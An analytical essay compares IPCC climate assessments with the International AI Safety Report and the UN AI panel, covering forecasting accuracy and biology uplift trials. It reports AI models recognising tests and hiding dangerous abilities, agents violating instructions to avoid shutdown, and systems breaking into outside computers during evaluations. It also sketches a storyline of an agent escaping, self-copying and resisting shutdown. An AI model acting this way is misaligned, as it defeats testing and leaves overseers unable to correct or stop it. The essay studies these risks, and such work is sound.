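The IPCC's 2021 position on a collapse completed before 2100 is a fair reading of divided evidence. In complex models, the circulation still weakens this century but does not stop, and the best-known estimate of an earlier date has not held up under scrutiny. The 2007 and 2013 reports are harder to defend, because they treated agreement among the models as if it showed the models were right. The IPCC had corrected this by 2021, before the Ditlevsens' paper or the letter appeared, and the correction made its assessment more alarming.

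The IPCC understated the risk by focusing on the chance of collapse before 2100. A government deciding on emissions needs to know the chance that this century's warming will make a later shutdown unavoidable, but the estimate for 2100 leaves this out. The 2019 report's estimate for 2300 came closer, and the IPCC could have given it the same prominence.

The IPCC is also harder to check here than on sea level. For the 2007 sea-level table, the authors could at least estimate roughly what they had left out, but nobody knows whether the circulation has a threshold within reach. The two equations that Morr's team compared fit the same 150 years of data and then diverge completely, so a good match with the past is little help in judging which future to expect.

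Buck, Caesar and colleagues (2026) ran into the same difficulty in *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment*. They had 13 climate scientists write an IPCC-style assessment of the circulation with a Google AI system, and chose the topic because the evidence on it conflicts. They could measure how quickly the drafts settled into a final text, but they had no correct answer to check that text against.

*Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic atmospheric and oceanic circulations* cites an estimate that direct measurements of the circulation must run for 29 to 67 years to detect a decline, so one would become detectable some time between 2033 and 2071. The Gulf Stream may give a clearer sign. In a detailed ocean simulation in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026), the current shifted 219 km north within two years, a few decades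 before the circulation collapsed. Satellites already show a slow northward drift, which is consistent with a weakening circulation, whether or not it later collapses.

The most worrying observation would be an end to deep mixing in the Labrador, Irminger and Nordic Seas, which preceded the shutdowns in the extended model runs. If mixing stopped in all three and the measured flow kept falling, the IPCC's "medium confidence" would be hard to maintain. If mixing continued into the 2060s, that would be evidence against the models in which the circulation shuts down, although a collapse triggered later would still be possible.

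## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel on AI

Governments have asked scientists whether the Atlantic circulation has a tipping point within reach and whether future AI systems could escape human control. Neither question has a known answer. For AI, the nearest counterparts to the IPCC are the International AI Safety Report, which has come out twice, and a panel of 40 experts that the United Nations set up in 2025. Governments have much less say over the text of either than over an IPCC summary, and no delegation can strike out a warning. But more depends on the judgment of a few people, above all Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel.

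### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, asked for the International AI Safety Report. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) assesses the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task, and ways to manage those risks.

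As chair, Bengio has "ultimate responsibility" for the text. He works with two lead writers and about 30 others, mostly from universities and research institutes. The figure of more than 100 experts often cited for the report includes advisers. The IPCC spreads responsibility among several hundred authors and editors, chosen largely from government nominations.

Governments nominate advisers to the AI report, but not its writers. The advisory panel has members from 29 countries, the European Union, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The United States is not among them, although its companies build many of the most capable systems. The advisers gave "technical feedback only", and the writers had full discretion over the content. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice on the panel, members will also promote the findings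 in their own countries. Saudi Arabia reportedly resisted a line on fossil fuels in the IPCC's latest Synthesis Report. Its nominee on the AI panel can object to a sentence but cannot keep it out.

The drawback of this freedom is that no government has agreed to anything in the AI report. Delegates who approve an IPCC summary cannot easily disown it at the next climate talks. The AI report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, or even those of the chair.

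Outside specialists read early drafts of the International AI Safety Report. A fuller draft then goes to advisers, senior scientists, civil society groups and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses. The writers take up comments "where appropriate". The IPCC publishes its authors' written replies to reviewers, and those replies showed outsiders that some reviewers had questioned the 2035 date for the Himalayan glaciers. Unless the AI report's writers publish a similar record, outsiders can't tell whether a company persuaded them to remove a warning or an adviser persuaded them to add one.

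The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, and the IPCC works under the same restriction. Both still describe what governments and companies could do, and the AI report's chapter on managing risks runs to about 50 pages.

The International AI Safety Report differs from the IPCC's reports most in its schedule. The 2026 edition covers research published before December 2025, about two months before its release, while an IPCC volume may have to serve for seven years. Even so, the AI report's account of hacking ability dated quickly. Its main example in February was a system that found 77% of the software flaws in a competition. By April, new models such as Anthropic's Mythos were finding flaws nobody knew about, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026)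 described this in July and reported that the best score on a test of reproducing known flaws had risen from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year.

### How the 2026 edition words the worst cases

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. They write in their executive summary that "current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks" but are improving in relevant areas. They also warn that AI models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

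The warning weakens the reassurance, because testing is one of the main ways to learn what a system cannot do. Suppose evaluators put a 5% chance on a model having some dangerous ability, and their test catches the ability 90% of the time. A clean result lowers the chance to about 0.5%. If half of the models the test would have caught recognise it and hide the ability, the test catches only 45%, and a clean result lowers the chance only to about 2.8%.

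The writers attach no confidence level to either statement. IPCC authors would normally have had to choose one, which would have forced them to weigh the reassurance against the warning. Stating a confidence level does not prevent misplaced confidence. In 2013, when the IPCC assessed the Atlantic circulation, its authors had high confidence in models that might share an error. But because they had stated their confidence, readers could see when it later fell.

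Bengio and colleagues write that AI systems can provide details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they "could not exclude the possibility" that the models could help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The IPCC used similar wording in 2007 when it said that larger values of sea-level rise could not be excluded. A company could use the phrase whether it thought the chance was 1% or 40%. The phrase also describes what the companies concluded from their own tests, and the summary includes no separate estimate from Bengio and colleagues. They do say that it is hard to assess how far practical obstacles, such as getting hold of materials, still stop people who want such weapons.

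The International AI Safety Report calls it "plausible" that AI progress up to 2030 could slow or plateau, continue at its current rate or "accelerate dramatically". It names shortages of data or energy as possible causes of a slowdown, and AI systems speeding up AI research as a possible cause of acceleration. It also includes four OECD scenarios, ranging from stagnation to acceleration, and forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters. The executive summary gives no probabilities for any of the outcomes.

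The word "plausible" leaves readers to supply their own probability. Suppose preparing for acceleration costs a government 1 unit and would prevent 10 units of damage if acceleration happened. One minister could reasonably read "plausible" as 5%, expect preparation to prevent 0.5 units of damage, and do nothing, while another could just as reasonably read it as 35%, expect it to prevent 3.5 units, and go ahead.

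The writers are more open about disagreement on some subjects than on others. They report that some economists expect new jobs to make up for those lost to AI, while others expect large falls in employment and wages. They also leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI in computer security. The summary's paragraph on loss of control does not set out experts' views in this way. Under the rules outlined in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), writers should acknowledge where and why experts disagree, work towards consensus, and note dissenting views if differences remain. In the introduction the writers acknowledge that contributors "differ on some points", but do not make clear whether catastrophe is one of them.

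One of the four faults that can make an assessment understate a risk is a central estimate that is too low. That fault hardly applies here, because the summary gives no estimate for the worst outcomes. The range for 2030 can't be too narrow either, because it runs from stagnation to dramatic acceleration, which covers nearly everything that might happen. But almost no outcome could prove that range wrong, a flaw the InterAcademy Council also criticized in some of the IPCC's 2007 statements on climate impacts.

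The International AI Safety Report also avoids repeating the IPCC's 2007 sea-level omission. It names and includes the process most likely to raise the top of the range, AI research done by AI. The second edition covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI's abilities, leaving out privacy, copyright, bias and environmental harm, which the first edition covered. This narrower scope, which the report also discloses, tilts it towards severe risks.

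The most plausible criticism is that the wording is muted, and the best evidence for this is the sentence about what current systems lack. Nobody softened that sentence to satisfy a government. It may have been fair given the evidence available in December 2025, but a busy official could easily take it to mean that the risk is remote.

### The UN panel

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by a resolution adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel must write a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and may issue shorter briefs on particular subjects. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join. The Secretary-General proposed 40 of them, taking government nominations into account, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. No country has more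 than two members, and members serve for three years, according to NDTV's *UN Report Sees Enormous Potential Benefits And Big Risks From AI*. At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

Governments argued about how much control to keep over the panel. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for political influence. The resolution left much unsettled, including how the panel should make its own rules. In the IPCC and the similar body for biodiversity, a plenary of member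 governments decides the rules.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments nominate | authors | advisers | candidates for membership |
| Final say over the summary | governments and authors, line by line | chair and writers | the 40 members |
| Time between reports | five to seven years | about one year | one year |
| Disagreement | authors must record valid views they cannot reconcile | writers may note dissent | panel must document it, with no published method |
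| Fixed words for probability | yes | none in the executive summary | none |

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (May 2025), published before the resolution, suggested a middle way. Experts would draft the report, and a separate advisory council could add dissenting footnotes or change the wording by a two-thirds vote. With 30 voters, 20 would have to agree to delete a warning, whereas one determined government can hold up an IPCC summary. The UN did not adopt the idea, and its FAQ states that the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval.

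The panel released its first publication, a preliminary report, on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting and days before a UN conference on AI governance in Geneva. The next annual report will inform a second conference in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* web page. The panel also plans briefs on the environment, child safety and how well existing rules work.

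The members describe their text as a "broad consensus" and do not expect anyone to endorse every point. An alarming or reassuring sentence can therefore stay in the text despite one member's objection. It is unclear how many objections it would take to remove a sentence.

The wording on loss of control is stronger than in the February report. The panel writes that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that evidence is accumulating of AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) violating their instructions. In laboratory tests, some did so to avoid being shut down. This does not contradict the February statement, since a system can disobey without being able to escape permanently. The panel also writes that AI is lowering the level of expertise needed for biological misuse, but that the extent of the risk remains "poorly understood".

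The members give numbers for the economy. In one survey, economists' median forecast for US productivity growth by 2030 was 1.2% a year, rising to about 2% if AI advances quickly. The members also cite estimates ranging from a gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output, and explain that experts disagree mostly about how labour markets will absorb AI. They give no comparable numbers for loss of control or engineered pandemics. IPCC authors have likewise given numbers for what they can model and described the rest in words.

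The panel's account of the future is also narrower than the International AI Safety Report's. It describes short-, medium- and long-term stages ending in self-improving agents and exponential acceleration. The panel says shortages of energy and data may hamper progress, but it describes no path on which progress stalls. More hopefully, the middle stage includes mature tools for understanding AI models and established rules for governing them. The panel assigns no probabilities to any of this. It cites research showing that the length of software task AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. Over two years, that length would grow from one hour to 64 at the faster rate and to about 11 at the slower one, so the panel's prediction that agents will "soon" handle work lasting days or weeks could be off by years.

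One omission comes from the resolution, which limits the panel to non-military uses of AI and so excludes chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military. A government's weapons programme may have more money and skill than a lone novice, so the exclusion could remove a serious part of the danger. The panel disclosed this omission, as the IPCC did with its own in 2007, but governments had ruled the topic out before the panel began to write.

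The two reports do not independently confirm each other. Besides Bengio, panel members Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf served as senior advisers on the February report. The panel also cites that report repeatedly, including for its main theme, that conclusive evidence may arrive too late to act on.

### Criticism from two directions

A week after the UN launch, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published the most detailed criticism. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) ask why the report gives so much prominence to catastrophic risk and the most advanced systems, and "much thinner treatment" to the harms and inequalities of existing AI. They note that this emphasis matches the research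 agendas of some of the panel's best-known members. They do not call the report alarmist, but they argue that without an explanation of how the panel ranked its subjects, readers cannot tell whether the emphasis reflects considered judgment or just who happened to be on the panel.

The report's layout supports them less than its publicity does. Of the eight findings in its main part, only those on measuring AI's abilities and on agents deal mainly with the dangers of advanced systems. Others cover neglected languages, unequal access, disinformation and human rights. The members write that they tried to balance optimism and pessimism and chose "some of the most pressing" subjects. That is only a partial answer, because they do not explain how they decided what was pressing.

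Tucker and colleagues also argue that the panel smoothed over disagreement that its mandate required it to record. This criticism is fair on catastrophic risk but not on economics, where the panel reports the range of views. They want the panel to publish its threshold for consensus, explain minority positions and use calibrated language about uncertainty. Oppenheimer's group asked the IPCC for much the same in 2007, though Oppenheimer feared that consensus hid high estimates of risk, while the Umeå researchers suspect that it hides doubts about the panel's priorities.

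Finally, they object that the panel relies on company results and closely related research for its claims about what AI can do, even though it warns that companies largely test their own systems. The resulting error could be in either direction, since a company may exaggerate its models' abilities to impress investors or play down their dangers to avoid regulation.

It is harder to find a named critic who argues in similar detail that the reports are too cautious. The best evidence for that view comes from the co-chairs. The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* reported Bengio's statement at the launch that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it grows more capable. Ressa went further, calling the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" too high, according to Capital FM's *UN Scientific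 Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*. The panel's text refers to catastrophic outcomes but not to a danger to the species.

So at least one co-chair speaks more strongly alone than the 40 members do together, and two ozone scientists recalled a similar pattern in their colleagues' views on climate. This is weak evidence that consensus lowered the panel's estimate of the risk. Ressa was speaking to the press, where people tend to speak strongly, and nobody has published what the other 38 members think. Bengio's "cannot guarantee" is also consistent with any probability above zero.

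Industry ties may also make the panel cautious. Oweke reports that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, some of which have been accused of suppressing employees' unfavourable research. The UN requires members to disclose their interests but has not said that it will publish the declarations, as the Umeå researchers want. If the four pressed for a milder text, they had limited success, because the panel wrote that assurance of safety now "largely depends on developer goodwill".

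## Does the climate experience carry over to AI assessments?

Some researchers expect an IPCC for AI to understate risks, as they think the climate IPCC did. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity and risk modelling. Participants liked the idea of one organisation comparing independent risk models and giving governments a single overview. But they noted that the need for consensus had exposed the IPCC to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates, and that its reports had understated how fast the climate was changing. Jackson and colleagues expect similar pressure on an AI body, because AI companies gain by making their systems' risks look small.

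In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani cites Michael Oppenheimer's criticism that the IPCC's search for consensus draws attention away from extreme outcomes. Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who helped write the first International AI Safety Report, adds that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks.

The argument that AI assessments will understate severe outcomes has three steps, each only partly right: climate assessments understated some severe outcomes, the causes apply to expert assessments in general, and AI assessments share those causes.

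Climate assessments did understate some outcomes, but the workshop's claim is too broad. Temperature has risen about as fast as the IPCC projected, and the clearest understatements concerned ice. Government pressure is also a poor explanation for the best-known case, the 2007 sea-level table. Scientists decided how to treat ice flow in that table, and the German delegation wanted a stronger warning than the scientists gave.

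Two of the proposed causes of understatement, missing processes and slow publication, can affect any field. A third, the fear of raising false alarms, depends on what a particular group of scientists admires and who attacks them, so it may not affect AI assessments.

### Why AI reports might understate

Nobody can yet calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe the way engineers calculate the chance of a reactor accident. Risk modellers estimate only a few chosen scenarios, so workshop participants thought many current methods give only a lower bound on the total risk. Loss of control is especially difficult to cover because it has no precedent. Modellers also can't check their models against past catastrophes, as insurers check flood models against flood records.

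Most of these models also treat the steps of a scenario as independent. If an AI system has a 50% chance of completing each of an attack's five steps, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time when the chances are independent, but half the time when one underlying skill decides all five. Jackson and colleagues think AI abilities tend to rise together, since a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Modellers leave such links out partly because their number grows quickly, from 10 pairs among five quantities to 45 among ten. The ice-sheet experts faced the same problem, and links between ice sheets lengthened the tail of their estimates.

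AI evidence also goes out of date faster than climate evidence. The February 2026 report's main example of hacking ability was obsolete by April. As long as AI abilities keep rising, an out-of-date report will usually understate the risks.

Unpublished evidence is another cause of understatement, and it is a stronger one for AI than for climate. Climate scientists publish their satellite and tide-gauge records, but much of the evidence about AI systems belongs to the companies that build them. Workshop participants complained that developers publicise successes rather than failures. Companies also have a reason to keep quiet about a danger they have not yet fixed, because disclosing it may lead to lawsuits.

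### Why the parallel is loose

Climate modellers could all miss the same process because their models had much in common. AI assessors have no shared physical model that could lead them all to the same error, and their estimates are much further apart. When 22 forecasters and domain experts who disagreed about AI worked together, the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. A committee could combine these into 10% by averaging them or 1.5% by taking the geometric mean (the square root of their product), and nobody can show which figure would understate the risk.

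Many AI researchers have also taken public positions. Yoshua Bengio has warned of catastrophe for years, while others call AI a normal technology. Signing an alarming sentence would do little harm to the reputation of a scientist known for worrying, but more to that of one known for dismissing the danger. The slant of an AI report may therefore depend mostly on who writes it, as the Umeå researchers argued about the IPCC.

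Commercial interests also push in both directions, since AI companies want to impress investors as well as reassure regulators. The workshop mentioned only the companies' wish to look safe. On climate, organised criticism came mostly from industries that wanted the danger to look small.

### Forecasters and AI tests

Past forecasts offer a more direct check on whether experts underestimate AI. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). In late 2025 it asked them to predict the best score any model would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.

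OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute commented that the median expert seemed to be "substantially underestimating" progress. It cautioned that the problems change over time and later scores could be lower, although its question will resolve at 33% or more.

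A reader commented under the post that the test had only 15 problems, so the experts' 14% amounted to about two of them. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems in total. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time, and if five equally good models tried, the chance that at least one did so would be about 20%. The forecast was probably too low, but this result is only a small piece of evidence. Forecasts also varied widely around the median, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

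The Forecasting Research Institute's older Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives better evidence. In 2022, 169 domain experts and superforecasters made forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, lists the probability each group had given to results that AI systems later achieved.

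| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four results were independent, the domain experts' probabilities would imply a one in 500 chance of all four happening. But they are not independent, because general progress in AI raises every score. If a single surprise caused all four, the chance would be close to the lowest of the four probabilities, or about one in twelve. For the superforecasters, the lowest probability is about one in 43, which makes bad luck a less plausible explanation for their misses.

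The Olympiad result was partly luck. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder. In July 2026, however, several systems earned perfect scores on that year's problems.

The tournament's participants were not cautious about every technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters also did worse overall than a simple rule that extends the current trend. They may have underestimated AI because they expected its progress to slow down, but we can't tell from the scores alone.

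Neither exercise asked its participants to agree on an answer, so the need for consensus is unlikely to have caused the low forecasts. However, the tournament tested whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, which may have drawn some of its forecasts together. Individual questioning about ice sheets gave higher figures than the IPCC's, but the individual medians on AI tests were too low, so replacing an agreed text with a survey's median would not have helped there.

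### Forecasts that ran ahead

Other forecasts have been about right or too high. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the pooled forecast from a survey about AI in 2025 was about right on test scores, too low on revenue and too high on how prominent AI would be as a public issue. Respondents chose to take part, so they may follow AI more closely than most experts do.

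The AI Futures Project also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and their abilities surge. Its researchers later conceded that they had overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025. When they wrote the scenario, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had not yet published a study that found AI slowed programmers down. The researchers now think the speed-up did not reach the level they had assumed until late 2025.

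Forecasts of when general AI will arrive have moved both later and earlier. Three of the project's researchers pushed back their expected dates during 2025, but two of them brought the dates forward again in 2026. A forecaster at METR wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that software predictions made on 14 January 2026 already felt "much too conservative" the following month. If experts always underestimated AI, nearly all the revisions would bring the dates closer.

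### Better test scores and real harm

AI systems can exceed experts' expectations on tests without causing more harm than experts expect. The best evidence for this comes from biology. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a METR post (2026) by a researcher who worked on a later laboratory trial. The questions did not test whether a beginner could use that knowledge in a laboratory.

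*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, help novices with laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either only the internet or both the internet and LLMs with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence.

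Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The LLM group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and got further on nearly every intermediate step. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that LLMs multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM.

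So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, because the trial used mid-2025 models and people who were still learning to use them. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with newer models. Some commentators also argue that novices are the wrong people to test, because AI will help skilled biologists first.

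Experts had expected a larger effect. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the outcome (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| Share of novices completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
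| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the laboratory work best, but their forecasts were the least accurate and were too alarming. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain. After learning the result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate, from 0.3% to 0.2%, of the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it.

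The gap between AI test scores and harm probably depends on the kind of danger. Making a virus takes laboratory skill, so better answers to questions give novices only part of what they lack. If 90% of novices could already find a usable method online and 6% of those could carry it out, an LLM that gave every novice a usable method would raise the success rate only from 5.4% to 6%.

Work on a computer has no such bottleneck. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with LLMs were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. LLMs working alone often did better than the novices using them. Experts who underestimate AI's abilities are therefore more likely to underestimate harm from hacking, which a system can do entirely by itself, than harm from engineered viruses.

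### The incidents of 2026

Hacking also provided the first real test of an AI assessment's wording. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reassured readers that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control, but also warned about models that exploit loopholes in tests. Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI systems had broken into outside organisations' computers during security evaluations.

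Those incidents do not refute the reassurance, because neither company reported that it had permanently lost control. They also fit the warning, since an AI system that breaks out of an evaluation is exploiting weaknesses in that evaluation. But the report's wording was too reassuring, because an official who read in February that current systems could not pose such risks would hardly have expected break-ins at real organisations by the summer.

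Going further is difficult because the executive summary gave no probabilities. If it had put the chance of such a break-in within a year at 5%, and a rival group had put it at 40%, the disclosures would favour the rival's estimate by eight to one. The incidents also come from only two companies' disclosures, and nobody knows how many others went unreported.

### Which climate remedies would work for AI

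Critics of climate reports have mainly asked for separate descriptions of unlikely but severe outcomes and for individual expert judgments published beside the agreed text. The IPCC adopted some of both in 2021. Its chapter on sea level described step by step how a very large rise could happen and named a glacier to watch.

Descriptions of this kind, often called storylines, suit AI well because they don't require a probability estimate. The scenarios in the February report describe how fast AI might progress, not how a loss of control would unfold. A storyline could begin with an AI agent that breaks out of a test, continue with one that copies itself to outside computers, and end with one that nobody can shut down. Readers could then see how far along this sequence events had gone.

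Storylines would work better with a method that Jackson and colleagues propose for risk models. The modellers would list every assumption with its evidence and their confidence in it, and revise the list when a much stronger AI model or a new kind of attack appears. Even the International AI Safety Report's yearly schedule is too slow for these revisions. Readers may also take a vivid storyline for a forecast, as many did with the RCP8.5 emissions scenario, so writers would have to label it as a storyline on every page where it appears.

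Questioning experts individually about AI works best when the answers will be known soon. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what would follow if AI systems reached particular results in AI research. Parry and colleagues asked similar questions about biology. Their forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if a future trial found that novices with LLMs succeeded five times as often as those without. Governments could use such answers to decide in advance how to respond to a test result.

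One part of the climate method, Roger Cooke's rule of giving more weight to experts who do well on test questions, does not work for distant catastrophes. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on existential risk, so weighting them by accuracy would barely change the long-term estimate. Some workshop participants wanted to try LLMs as substitute experts because human ones are scarce, but the estimates would then come from the same kind of system whose risks are being estimated.

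Assessors should publish the full spread of answers. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. A report that printed only a typical expert's range would leave out the disagreement. Because the width of a range grows with the square root of the variation, that range would be about 30% too narrow, before accounting for any errors in the experts' own judgments. The panel's forecasts also fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings, and readers should be able to see how many experts agree with those warnings.

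The easiest version would be for the 40 members of the UN panel to each write down a few probabilities before they begin drafting, and to publish them without names beside the report. If these private estimates were consistently higher than the text implies, that would be the first direct evidence that consensus softens warnings. Bommasani suggests surveying researchers before and after debates at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. That would reach more people, but few of them specialise in catastrophic risk.

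None of these methods can bring in evidence that companies keep to themselves. Workshop participants pointed to aviation, where NASA runs a reporting system that the United States set up because companies hesitated to share safety data directly with regulators. They wanted a similar body for AI, outside both government and industry, and legal protection for companies that report a danger in good faith.
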